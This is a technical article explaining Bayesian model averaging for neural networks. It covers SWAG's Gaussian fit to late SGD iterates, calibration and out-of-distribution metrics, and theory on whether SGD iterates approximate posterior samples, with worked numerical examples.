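# Gaussian approximations to Bayesian model averaging in neural networks, and the limits of staying near one solution

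## Averaging a network's predictions over its possible weights

Bayesian model averaging makes predictions using many settings of a neural network's weights instead of one. Every setting that fits the training data contributes a prediction, and the more probable settings count for more. The main benefit is a better account of uncertainty, because the averaged prediction becomes less confident when plausible settings disagree about an input. Nobody can compute the exact average for a network of practical size, so researchers approximate it. One of the approximations that needs the least computation fits a single Gaussian, the multidimensional form of the bell curve, around the weights of one trained network.

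### Training and the posterior

A neural network classifier is a function with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. Here $w$ denotes the full list of weights, $x$ an input such as a photograph, and $y$ a label such as "cat". For any $w$, the network turns $x$ into a probability $p(y \mid x, w)$ for each label $y$. Training starts from random weights and changes them to reduce a loss, which measures how badly these probabilities fit a set of labelled examples. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, averaged over those examples.

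Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) reduces the loss in small steps. At each step the algorithm picks a random batch of examples, computes the slope of the loss on that batch with respect to every weight, and moves the weights a short way downhill:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \, \nabla L_{\text{batch}}(w_t)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. An epoch is a full pass through the training set, and an SGD iterate is the weight vector after a given step or epoch. Standard practice is to keep only the final iterate.

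A Bayesian treatment works with a probability distribution over $w$ instead. The prior, $p(w)$, expresses which weights are plausible before any data arrive; a common choice is a Gaussian centred on zero. The likelihood, $p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)$, is the probability that a network with weights $w$ gives to the labels in the training data $\mathcal{D}$. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the distribution over weights after seeing the data:

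$$p(w \mid \mathcal{D}) = \frac{p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)\, p(w)}{p(\mathcal{D})}$$

The negative logarithm of the posterior's numerator is the training loss summed over all examples, plus a penalty on large weights that comes from the Gaussian prior. Weights with low penalised loss therefore have high posterior density.

To predict the label of a new input, Bayesian model averaging weights each network's prediction by its posterior probability and adds everything up:

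$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid \mathcal{D})\, dw$$

As a simplified example, suppose a network had only three possible weight settings, with posterior probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and that for some photograph they gave "cat" probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. The average, weighted by the posterior probabilities, is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.67. Ordinary training would keep only the most probable setting, which gives 0.9.

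Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, describe classical training as a crude form of Bayesian inference that puts the whole posterior on one point $\hat{w}$, so that the integral over weights reduces to $p(y \mid x, \hat{w})$. This approximation is accurate if the posterior is sharply peaked and predictions hardly change across the peak. Wilson and Izmailov argue that these conditions usually don't hold for modern networks, because the data leave the weights badly underdetermined and different settings that fit equally well can amount to different explanations of the data.

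### Why the average needs approximating

The integral has no closed form because a network's output is a complicated, nonlinear function of its weights. Summing over a grid of weight values is also infeasible. With ten values per weight, a grid needs a hundred evaluations for two weights and $10^{11{,}000{,}000}$ for eleven million, a modest size for an image recognition network. The denominator $p(\mathcal{D})$ in Bayes' rule is an integral over the same space, so the exact posterior density cannot be computed even at a single point.

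What remains is sampling. Given $S$ weight vectors $w_1, \dots, w_S$ drawn from the posterior, a plain average of their predictions estimates the integral:

$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) \approx \frac{1}{S} \sum_{s=1}^{S} p(y \mid x, w_s)$$

If the draws are independent, the typical error of this estimate falls as $1/\sqrt{S}$, whatever the number of weights, but getting the draws is hard. Markov chain Monte Carlo methods produce them by moving through weight space under rules that, in the long run, visit each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) made the most thorough attempt on realistic networks in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, running one of these methods, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, on 512 of Google's TPU chips. A single sample could take tens of thousands of epochs of computation. They offered the result as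 a reference for checking methods that need less computation, and did not suggest that practitioners copy it.

Sampling has since become much less computationally demanding. Sommer and Rügamer (2026) argue in *Position* that sampling from a good starting point now takes about as long as the training that found that point, and they collect results in which researchers sampled between 11 million and 218 million weights. They also concede that no one can guarantee convergence in such large spaces with a realistic amount of computation. According to *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (2026), theoretical guarantees on how long a chain must run become uninformative from roughly a hundred dimensions. Prediction requires additional computation because every stored sample needs its own pass through the network.

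The alternative is to replace the posterior with a distribution $q(w)$ that is easy to sample, most often a Gaussian. SWAG, for example, estimates the mean and spread of its Gaussian from the weights that SGD produces late in one training run.

The posterior of a neural network has many peaks, while a Gaussian has only one. A mode, or basin, is one of these peaks together with the region of low loss around it. An approximation that covers only one mode, as a single Gaussian does, is called unimodal. Some modes differ only in the order of the hidden units in a layer, along with their connections, and so represent the same function. A layer of 100 units has $100!$ such orderings, which add nothing new to an average of predictions. But training runs from different random starts can also reach modes whose networks agree on the training data and disagree elsewhere, and including these can change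 the average. Modes are not necessarily isolated, since paths of low loss can connect separately trained solutions.

### Measuring the quality of probabilities

A classifier can have excellent accuracy and poor probabilities. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the frequency of being right: of all the predictions made with 80% confidence, about 80% should be correct. The common summary is expected calibration error (ECE). Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, define it by sorting $n$ test predictions into $M$ bins according to confidence and averaging the gap in each bin between accuracy and mean confidence:

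$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\, \bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

where $|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$. Take 100 predictions, 60 with confidence 0.95 and 40 with confidence 0.65. If 51 of the 60 are right (85%) and 26 of the 40 (65%), the gaps are 0.10 and 0, and ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.06.

ECE is easy to read, but a low score can be misleading. Mucsányi and colleagues point out that a model scores a perfect zero if it gives every prediction the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy, even though this doesn't help distinguish safe predictions from risky ones. The score also depends on the choice of bins.

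Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is harder to game. It is the training loss from above computed on test data, the average of $-\log p(\text{correct label})$, and lower is better. All logarithms here are natural. A probability of 0.9 on the correct answer adds 0.105 to the sum being averaged, 0.5 adds 0.693, and 0.01 adds 4.605, so one confident mistake can outweigh dozens of good predictions. NLL is a proper scoring rule, which means that reporting the true probabilities gives the best expected score. However, it mixes calibration with accuracy. A lower NLL may reflect better calibration or just more correct answers, so it is useful to report ECE as well.

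Both measures need inputs whose correct label is among the network's classes. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection concerns inputs that are unlike the training data. For example, a network trained to sort photographs into ten kinds of animal and vehicle must still divide its probability among those ten when given a picture of a house number. Ideally, an uncertainty score computed from its predictions will be higher for the house number than for a photograph like those in the training data, so that a threshold can separate the two.

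The usual measure of success is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of unfamiliar inputs caught against the share of familiar inputs wrongly flagged as the threshold moves. The area under it is the chance that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty score than a random familiar one. If three familiar inputs score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and two unfamiliar inputs score 0.3 and 0.6, the unfamiliar input has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 however many inputs of each kind the test contains. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a model's AUROC can be high or low whether or not it is well calibrated.

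### Two sources of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the input. For example, a handwritten digit may be a 1 or a 7, and more training data will not settle which. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing which weights are right. It appears as disagreement among plausible networks, and in principle, enough data of the right kind removes it. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, caution that the division is partly a modelling convention, since the same variation can count as either kind depending on the model and the features it uses.

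The standard way to separate the two uses entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$, which is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when every class has an equal share. The entropy of the averaged prediction splits exactly into two terms:

$$\underbrace{H\Bigl(\tfrac{1}{S}\sum_s p_s\Bigr)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{S}\sum_s H(p_s)}_{\text{expected entropy}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{mutual information}}$$

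where $p_s$ is the prediction of the network with weights $w_s$. Expected entropy stands for aleatoric uncertainty. Mutual information measures how much learning the identity of the sampled network would reveal about the predicted label, and it stands for epistemic uncertainty.

Splitting the total entropy is useful because the total alone cannot distinguish disagreement between networks from ambiguity in the input. Suppose one network gives two classes the probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and another gives them (0.1, 0.9). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), with a total entropy of 0.693. Each network on its own has an entropy of 0.325, so the mutual information is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368. This reflects the networks' disagreement, which one would hope to see on an unfamiliar input. If both networks instead give (0.5, 0.5), the total entropy is still 0.693, but the expected entropy is also 0.693 and the mutual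 information is zero, because both networks make the same prediction.

Mutual information measures disagreement among sampled networks, so it is zero on every input when there is only one network. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) shows that it cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of classes or the number of sampled networks, whichever is smaller. With two networks, it is at most ln 2 ≈ 0.693, even if there are a thousand classes.

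The split is still only rough. Mutual information can be small even when networks disagree, if each one is unsure. For example, the predictions (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) favour different classes, yet their mutual information is only 0.020. Expected entropy also doesn't necessarily equal the real ambiguity of the labels. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) proves that the two are equal, on average over groups of inputs, under a condition stronger than ordinary calibration. In practice, expected entropy and mutual information also tend to rise and fall together. Christensen and colleagues held out three classes of two image datasets to serve as unfamiliar inputs. In their comparison of network sizes, expected entropy often detected these inputs better than mutual information did, although it is supposed to measure aleatoric uncertainty. AUROC figures therefore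 depend on the choice of score as well as on the method that produced the samples.

### Three views of the single Gaussian

Researchers disagree about how much of the Bayesian average one Gaussian can recover. Some consider it a good practical approximation. Wilson and Izmailov hold that even a poor Gaussian will generally improve on a single point, and Gillis and Trappenberg credit SWAG with good calibration on familiar data from one training run. Others, including Wilson and Izmailov when compute is less limited, maintain that good uncertainty estimates need several solutions from different modes, because they expect samples from one mode to agree too much, especially on unfamiliar inputs. A deep ensemble takes this approach by averaging the predictions of networks trained separately from different random starts. A more sceptical position is that even the exact average need not detect unfamiliar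 inputs, because the posterior reflects the prior and the network's architecture, and Bayes' rule does not require plausible networks to disagree away from the training data. Izmailov and colleagues' computationally intensive sampling gives this position mixed support, since their near-exact averages detected unfamiliar inputs well but predicted surprisingly poorly when the test data shifted away from the training data.

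## Fitting one Gaussian to the late steps of training

SWAG, short for SWA-Gaussian, uses weight vectors that ordinary training throws away. Late in training, SGD has reached weights that fit the data well, but they keep moving because each batch gives a slightly different gradient. They can move farther in directions where the loss rises gently than in steep ones, because less pulls them back. Maddox, Garipov and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, argue that the late iterates therefore contain information about the shape of the posterior, and that a Gaussian with the same mean and spread is a usable approximation to it. The theory behind this argument requires conditions that real networks don't fully meet, but the method is easy to run regardless.

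### Averaging the iterates

A conventional schedule lowers the learning rate towards zero, so the iterates settle at one point and stop exploring. SWAG takes a different schedule, and the mean of its Gaussian, from an earlier method called stochastic weight averaging (SWA). Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018), in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*, trained most of their networks in the usual way for about three quarters of the usual number of epochs, then continued with a constant and fairly high learning rate. They recorded the weights at the end of each epoch of this second phase and averaged them:

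$$w_{\text{SWA}} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{i=1}^{T} w_i$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight vector after epoch $i$ of the second phase, which lasts $T$ epochs. SWA only has to store a running average and update it once per epoch. Learning rates between the largest and smallest values of the conventional schedule usually worked best. Averaging iterates is much older than SWA. *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (2025) traces it to work by Ruppert in 1988 and Polyak in 1990.

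The average can be far more accurate than the individual weights that go into it. Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues trained a large image classifier, Wide ResNet-28-10, from scratch at a fixed learning rate on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The individual iterates had an accuracy of about 65%, and their average reached 81.7%. The researchers explain this by the geometry of a Gaussian in $d$ dimensions, where nearly all samples lie at about the same distance from the centre, roughly $\sqrt{d}$ when each direction is measured in standard deviations. If the iterates resemble such samples, they lie around the edge of a region of good weights and almost never in the middle, where their average falls.

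That average stays in the basin SGD had already reached, so a Gaussian centred on it is a unimodal approximation from the start. It also does part of the work of averaging predictions. Write $\Delta_i = w_i - w_{\text{SWA}}$ for the deviation of an iterate from the average, and let $f(w)$ be the probability the network gives to some class. For small deviations,

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_i f(w_i) - f(w_{\text{SWA}}) \approx \nabla f(w_{\text{SWA}}) \cdot \frac{1}{T}\sum_i \Delta_i + \text{terms of order } \Delta^2$$

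and the first term vanishes because the deviations sum to zero. Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues checked this on a run with a learning rate that rose and fell in cycles. Consecutive networks from the run gave the same label to at most 87.33% of test images, while the network with averaged weights agreed with the averaged predictions on 95.26%. A Gaussian around $w_{\text{SWA}}$ can therefore improve on $w_{\text{SWA}}$ itself only if it is wide enough for the second-order terms to matter.

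### Estimating the covariance

A Gaussian over weights needs a mean and a covariance matrix, which records how much each weight varies and how each pair of weights varies together. SWAG uses $w_{\text{SWA}}$ as the mean. For a network with $d$ weights, the full covariance matrix has $d^2$ entries. With eleven million weights, that is about $1.2 \times 10^{14}$ entries, too many to store in practice. Maddox and colleagues replace the full matrix with the average of two estimates that take much less memory.

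The first estimate treats every weight as independent of the others. Alongside the running average of the weights, the algorithm keeps a running average of their squares, $\overline{w^2}$. At the end of training, the variance of each weight is the mean of its squares minus the square of its mean:

$$\Sigma_{\text{diag}} = \text{diag}\bigl(\overline{w^2} - w_{\text{SWA}}^2\bigr)$$

with the squares taken weight by weight. A Gaussian with only this covariance is a method in its own right, SWAG-Diagonal. It misses any tendency of weights to move together, and in a neural network many do, since a change in one layer can compensate for a change in another.

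The second estimate captures such joint movement. After each epoch the algorithm computes the deviation $D_i = w_i - \bar{w}_i$, where $\bar{w}_i$ is the mean of the first $i$ iterates. It has to use this running mean because the final mean is not available until training ends. It keeps only the last $K$ deviations, as the columns of a matrix $\hat{D}$, and forms

$$\Sigma_{\text{low-rank}} = \frac{1}{K-1}\, \hat{D}\hat{D}^{\top}$$

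The name comes from the rank of this matrix, which is at most $K$. The rank is the number of independent directions in which the matrix has any variance. Versions differ in the details. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025), for example, measures the deviations from the mean of the last few iterates only.

SWAG's approximate posterior combines the two:

$$q(w) = \mathcal{N}\Bigl(w_{\text{SWA}},\ \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(\Sigma_{\text{diag}} + \Sigma_{\text{low-rank}}\bigr)\Bigr)$$

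Both matrices already contain the variance of each individual weight, so adding them without the factor of one half would count that variance twice. *Bayesian Pseudo Posterior Mechanism for Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2025) describes the covariance as an average of the two estimates. However, the covariance between different weights appears only in the low-rank matrix, so the factor cuts it in half, and the weights are less correlated under SWAG's Gaussian than they were in the recorded iterates.

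### A worked example

Suppose a network has two weights, and the second phase of training lasts four epochs with $K = 3$.

| Epoch | Iterate $w_i$ | Running mean $\bar{w}_i$ | Deviation $D_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 2) | (3, 2) | (0, 0) |
| 2 | (7, 4) | (5, 3) | (2, 1) |
| 3 | (2, 0) | (4, 2) | (−2, −2) |
| 4 | (8, 2) | (5, 2) | (3, 0) |

The mean of the Gaussian is $w_{\text{SWA}} = (5, 2)$. The squares of the first weight average (9 + 49 + 4 + 64)/4 = 31.5, so its variance is 31.5 − 25 = 6.5. The squares of the second average 6, which gives a variance of 6 − 4 = 2. The last three deviations form the columns of $\hat{D}$, and the two estimates are

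$$\Sigma_{\text{diag}} = \begin{pmatrix} 6.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma_{\text{low-rank}} = \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 17 & 6 \\ 6 & 5 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 8.5 & 3 \\ 3 & 2.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Half their sum is the covariance of the fitted Gaussian:

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 7.5 & 1.5 \\ 1.5 & 2.25 \end{pmatrix}$$

The variances, 7.5 and 2.25, lie between the two estimates. The covariance has dropped from 3 to 1.5, and the correlation between the weights from 0.65 to 0.37.

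Sampling never requires the full matrix. The algorithm draws two lists of independent standard normal numbers, $z_1$ with one entry per weight and $z_2$ with one entry per stored deviation, and computes

$$\tilde{w} = w_{\text{SWA}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\, \Sigma_{\text{diag}}^{1/2} z_1 + \frac{1}{\sqrt{2(K-1)}}\, \hat{D} z_2$$

Suppose the draws are $z_1 = (0.5, -0.3)$ and $z_2 = (-1, 0.5, 0.2)$. The diagonal term multiplies each entry of $z_1$ by that weight's standard deviation and divides by $\sqrt{2}$, which gives (0.90, −0.30). For the low-rank term, $\hat{D} z_2$ is −1 × (2, 1) + 0.5 × (−2, −2) + 0.2 × (3, 0) = (−2.4, −2), and multiplying by $1/\sqrt{4}$ gives (−1.2, −1). The sampled weight vector is (5, 2) + (0.90, −0.30) + (−1.2, −1) = (4.70, 0.70), a point SGD never visited. Each new draw of $z_1$ and $z_2$ gives another network.

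### Predicting with the samples

SWAG estimates the Bayesian average by sampling weight vectors from the fitted Gaussian. It needs no separate step for the prior, because the penalty on large weights during training already supplies it.

Many image classifiers need one more operation because they contain batch normalisation. A batch normalisation layer rescales the signals passing through it by their mean and variance. During training it takes these from the current batch, and at test time it uses values stored during training. The stored values were collected with the weights SGD visited, but a newly sampled network produces signals with different means and variances. Maddox and colleagues therefore pass training data through every sampled network to collect new values before using that network to predict. When they skipped this step for a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100, the NLL became clearly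 worse. For ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, they used a random tenth of the training data for each sample, so 30 samples still require the equivalent of three full passes.

### Settings and cost

On CIFAR, Maddox and colleagues trained for 300 epochs and recorded the weights once per epoch after epoch 160. The mean and the diagonal variances are therefore computed from 140 iterates, while the low-rank part, with $K = 20$, uses only those from the last 20 epochs. For ImageNet, they downloaded trained networks and ran SGD for ten more epochs at a constant learning rate of 0.001, recording the weights four times per epoch. They drew 30 samples at test time in both cases.

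The choice of 30 samples came from a test on CIFAR-100, in which about three samples matched the NLL of the single network $w_{\text{SWA}}$ and about 30 gave stable accuracy. The evidence for $K = 20$ is weaker. On a smaller network, samples from a rank-20 Gaussian had the same accuracy as $w_{\text{SWA}}$ over the course of training, but accuracy is a poor measure of the quality of the uncertainty estimates, which are the reason for having a covariance. TorchUncertainty's ready-made implementation, *SWAG*, still defaults to 20 stored deviations, but to 16 samples.

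Maddox and colleagues also tried multiplying the summed covariance by factors other than one half. Factors below 1 did better on CIFAR-100, with 0.5 and 0.25 the best. The good result for 0.5 fits the argument about double counting, but no single factor can be right for every training run. Larger SGD steps scatter the iterates more widely, so the width of the Gaussian depends on the learning rate, which Maddox and colleagues suggest choosing by the likelihood on held-out data. *Bayesian Generative Adversarial Networks via Gaussian Approximation for Tabular Data Synthesis* (2026) makes the factor itself adjustable.

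SWAG adds negligible computation to training, since it updates its averages only once or a few times per epoch. The added memory is more significant, because SWAG stores the mean, the mean of the squares and $K$ deviations, a total of $K + 2$ vectors with one entry per weight. With $K = 20$ and eleven million weights of four bytes each, that is 22 × 44 megabytes, a little under one gigabyte, none of which has to be kept on the graphics processor. Drawing a sample takes about $K$ multiplications per weight. Prediction requires much more computation, at 30 passes through the network per input. SWAG therefore suits applications in which training time is limited and prediction can be slow or run in parallel. Maddox and colleagues give medical imaging as a possible example.

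Storing even 22 copies of a large language model's weights is a burden. *SWAG for Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2024) avoids most of this burden by applying SWAG only to the small set of extra weights that LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, adds to a frozen model. *Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces* (2026) also fine-tunes with SWAG, among other methods, and starts collecting weights after a fixed 10 or 25 epochs. Still, *Bayesian Generative Adversarial Networks via Gaussian Approximation for Tabular Data Synthesis* describes practical use of SWAG as niche.

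### The loss around the fitted Gaussian

Whether the Gaussian resembles the posterior is partly a question one can answer by looking. Maddox and colleagues took a 164-layer network trained on CIFAR-100 and computed the eigenvectors of its SWAG covariance, which are the directions in which the Gaussian is widest, second widest and so on. Starting at $w_{\text{SWA}}$, they moved the weights along one of these directions at a time and recorded the training loss, including the penalty on large weights:

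$$\phi(t) = L\Bigl(w_{\text{SWA}} + t\, \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}\Bigr)$$

where $v_i$ is the $i$-th eigenvector and $t$ the distance moved. The valley in the loss was wider in directions where SWAG had more variance. They also mapped the loss over two planes, one spanned by the first and second eigenvectors and the other by the third and fourth. In both, the contours of equal loss lined up well with the ellipses of the fitted Gaussian. Plots for other networks and for CIFAR-10 looked similar.

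SWAG-Diagonal had almost no variance in these same directions, because each direction combines small changes in a great many weights. When the weights move together, their small changes add up to a long movement, but a Gaussian that treats the weights as independent spreads the same total variance thinly over millions of directions. This is good evidence that the low-rank part is useful.

The plots can show that SWAG's ellipse is long where the valley is long, but not that it is as wide as the posterior. A Gaussian's density falls by a factor of about $e^{4.5}$, or 90, between its centre and three standard deviations out. The log posterior depends on the loss summed over all 50,000 training images, so this drop corresponds to a rise in the average loss of only 4.5/50,000 = 0.00009. The contours are much too coarse to reveal so small a rise. Izmailov (2023) reproduces the plots with labelled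 contours in *Deconstructing Models and Methods in Deep Learning*, and the two lowest loss values marked in the first plane are 0.084 and 0.091.

Maddox and colleagues expect SWAG to underestimate the variance in most of the directions they did not plot, because the SGD path occupies a tiny part of weight space and a random direction has almost no component within it. With $K = 20$ and eleven million weights, the stored deviations span at most 20 dimensions. In every direction perpendicular to those, the low-rank term adds no variance, which leaves only half of the diagonal estimate.

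It is also uncertain how much the main directions of the path reveal about the loss. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, proved that a long random walk in a high-dimensional space has most of its variance in a few directions, even without any loss to confine it. Feng and Tu (2020), in *How neural networks find generalizable solutions*, found the opposite of SWAG's pattern. In a small network that classified handwritten digits, the weights varied more in directions where the loss was steeper, apparently because the batch noise was stronger there.

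Kühn and Rosenow (2023), in *Correlated Noise in Epoch-Based Stochastic Gradient Descent*, attribute part of that result to artefacts of analysing a short path, but their own measurements also support the caveat. Each epoch uses every example once, so the batch errors within an epoch roughly cancel, which limits how far the weights move in flat directions. In a network with about 137,000 weights, they measured the variance along the 5,000 directions of highest curvature. Among the flatter of these, the variance shrank in proportion to the curvature, whereas a Gaussian posterior would be wider where the loss is flatter. This pattern appeared only after they subtracted a steady drift of the weights. SWAG does not subtract this drift, so some of its variance may reflect it.

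The missing variance matters only to the extent that the neglected directions affect predictions. Maddox and colleagues cite *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (Gur-Ari, 2018), which found that the gradient of the loss soon lies mostly within a few directions of high curvature. If the SGD path lies there too, SWAG covers the directions in which predictions change fastest. *Subspace Inference for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2019), a follow-up from the same group, relies on the path even more heavily by approximating the posterior only within the first few of the path's main directions.

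However, Gur-Ari's evidence concerns the loss on training data, and a direction that hardly affects familiar inputs may still affect unfamiliar ones. Suppose one pixel is black in every training image. The weights attached to it don't affect the training predictions, so they remain as uncertain as they were under the prior. But the penalty on large weights shrinks them towards zero during training. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021) concludes that SWAG, which builds its covariance from late iterates, probably has very low variance in such directions. Its sampled networks would then make nearly the same predictions for an image in which that pixel is bright, even though the training data contain no information about how the pixel should affect them.

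## Whether the steps of SGD behave like posterior samples

The idea of fitting a Gaussian to late SGD iterates comes from a theory of how those iterates move. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017) use a simple model of the loss to derive the stationary distribution of SGD, which is the distribution its iterates settle into at a constant learning rate. They also work out which learning rate brings this distribution closest to the posterior. The match can be exact in that model, but only if the noise in the gradients relates to the curvature of the loss in the right way, which it mostly doesn't in neural networks.

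### The spread of the iterates around a minimum

Take a network with a single weight, and let $\delta_t$ be its distance from the minimum at step $t$. If the loss is quadratic there with curvature $h$, its slope at distance $\delta$ is $h\delta$. A batch of $B$ examples gives this slope plus a random error $\varepsilon_t$. The error has variance $c/B$, where $c$ is the variance of the gradient from one example to the next. A step of SGD with learning rate $\eta$ is then

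$$\delta_{t+1} = (1 - \eta h)\,\delta_t - \eta\,\varepsilon_t$$

Each step shrinks the old deviation and adds new noise. The variance $v$ of the deviation stops changing when the two effects balance, so that $v = (1-\eta h)^2 v + \eta^2 c/B$. For small learning rates the term $\eta^2 h^2 v$ is negligible, and dropping it leaves

$$2hv = \frac{\eta}{B}\,c, \qquad \text{or} \qquad v = \frac{\eta c}{2hB}$$

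With many weights, the curvature becomes the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and $c$ becomes $C$, the covariance matrix of the per-example gradients. The iterates settle into a Gaussian centred on the minimum, and its covariance $\Sigma$ satisfies

$$H\Sigma + \Sigma H = \frac{\eta}{B}\,C$$

The posterior is also Gaussian in this model. Its negative logarithm is $N$ times the average loss, for $N$ training examples, so its covariance is $(NH)^{-1}$, or $1/(Nh)$ for one weight. The equation for the iterates does not contain $N$. With the learning rate and batch size fixed, doubling the data therefore halves the posterior variance but does not change the spread of the iterates.

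Suppose $h = 2$, $c = 1$, $N = 1000$ and $B = 100$. The posterior variance is 1/(1000 × 2) = 0.0005. With a learning rate of 0.1, the iterates have a variance of 0.1/(2 × 2 × 100) = 0.00025, half the posterior variance. With a rate of 0.2, the two variances are equal. Both results use the small-step approximation. Including the term it neglects raises the iterates' variance at a rate of 0.2 to 0.000625, which is 25% larger than the posterior variance.

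### Two kinds of gradient noise

If the noise is equally strong in every direction and independent between directions, then $C = cI$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, and the solution is

$$\Sigma = \frac{\eta c}{2B}\,H^{-1}$$

The iterates spread widely where the loss is flat and narrowly where it is steep, as the posterior does. With the learning rate $\eta = 2B/(Nc)$, their widths also match the posterior's. Maddox and colleagues illustrated this case with a two-dimensional bowl 20 times steeper in one direction than in the other. With equal noise in both directions, the SGD iterates settled into the correct Gaussian. Adding momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, changed the scale of the distribution but not its shape.

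If instead $C = H$, the solution is

$$\Sigma = \frac{\eta}{2B}\,I$$

When the covariance of the gradient noise is proportional to the Hessian, steeper directions pull the weights back harder but also receive proportionally more noise. The two effects cancel, so the raw iterates spread equally in all directions and lose the shape of the posterior. This happens even when the model is correct, because the gradient covariance equals the Hessian if the loss is a negative log-likelihood and the model's probabilities are the true ones.

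For other kinds of noise the learning rate has to be a compromise. With $d$ weights, the variance of the iterates relative to the posterior's, averaged over directions, is $N\,\text{tr}(H\Sigma)/d$, where tr (the trace) is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Taking the trace of both sides of the equation for $\Sigma$ gives $\text{tr}(H\Sigma) = \eta\,\text{tr}(C)/(2B)$, so this average ratio equals 1 when

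$$\eta^* = \frac{2B}{N}\,\frac{d}{\text{tr}(C)}$$

Mandt and colleagues obtain the same rate by minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the iterates' distribution to the posterior. The KL divergence measures the mismatch between two distributions and is zero only when they are identical.

Even the best learning rate can fit the posterior poorly. For two weights with curvatures 100 and 1, with $C = H$ and still with $N = 1000$ and $B = 100$, $\eta^*$ is about 0.004, and the iterates have a variance of about 0.00002 in both directions. The posterior variances are 0.00001 and 0.001, so the variance of the iterates is about twice what it should be in the steep direction and a fiftieth of what it should be in the flat one.

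### Restoring the shape, and the sandwich covariance

One remedy is to multiply every gradient by a matrix, which amounts to using different learning rates in different directions. Mandt and colleagues proved that the matrix $(2B/N)\,C^{-1}$ turns the iterates into samples from the exact posterior, under the assumptions of their model. They tested several versions on linear and logistic regressions with at most 11 input features, and measured the KL divergence from the posterior:

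| Method | Wine quality | Skin segmentation | Protein structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, one learning rate | 18.7 | 0.471 | 1000.9 |
| SGD, one rate per weight | 14.0 | 0.921 | 678.4 |
| SGD, full matrix | 0.7 | 0.005 | 1.8 |
| Gaussian fitted by direct optimisation | 44.7 | 5.74 | 478.1 |

Plain SGD came closer to the posterior than the directly optimised Gaussian on two datasets but was twice as far away on the third. Only the full matrix gave a close match on all three, and it is too large to store for a network with millions of weights.

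Another remedy is to average the iterates over windows of $T$ consecutive steps and treat each average as one sample. For long windows, the covariance of these averages is approximately

$$\frac{1}{TB}\,H^{-1} C H^{-1}$$

Statisticians call this form a sandwich covariance because $C$ lies between two copies of $H^{-1}$. When a window covers one pass through the data, $TB = N$, and the formula describes how much the fitted weights would vary if they were refitted to a new dataset of the same size. If $C = H$, it reduces to $(NH)^{-1}$, the posterior covariance, so averaging recovers the posterior's shape, which the raw iterates lose in this case.

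Mandt and colleagues concluded that, under favourable conditions, each pass yields one true posterior sample. Negrea, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Tuning Stochastic Gradient Algorithms for Statistical Inference via Large-Sample Asymptotics*, showed that this is wrong, because terms that Mandt and colleagues had treated as small are not small over a single pass. The size of the error follows from the original formula. With $C = H$, the variance of the averages in a direction of curvature $h$ is the posterior variance multiplied by

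$$1 - \frac{1 - e^{-x}}{x}, \qquad x = \frac{\eta h N}{B}$$

This factor is 0.90 for $x = 10$ but 0.05 for $x = 0.1$. SGD moves too slowly in flat directions for one pass to show its full range.

Negrea and colleagues also proved that the Gaussian description becomes accurate as the dataset grows, even if the model is wrong, and showed how to tune the algorithm. But their theorem assumes the number of weights stays fixed as the data increase, and their real-data tests were regressions with 150,000 and a million observations. An image classifier with eleven million weights and 50,000 training images has far more weights than images, so these results may not carry over to it.

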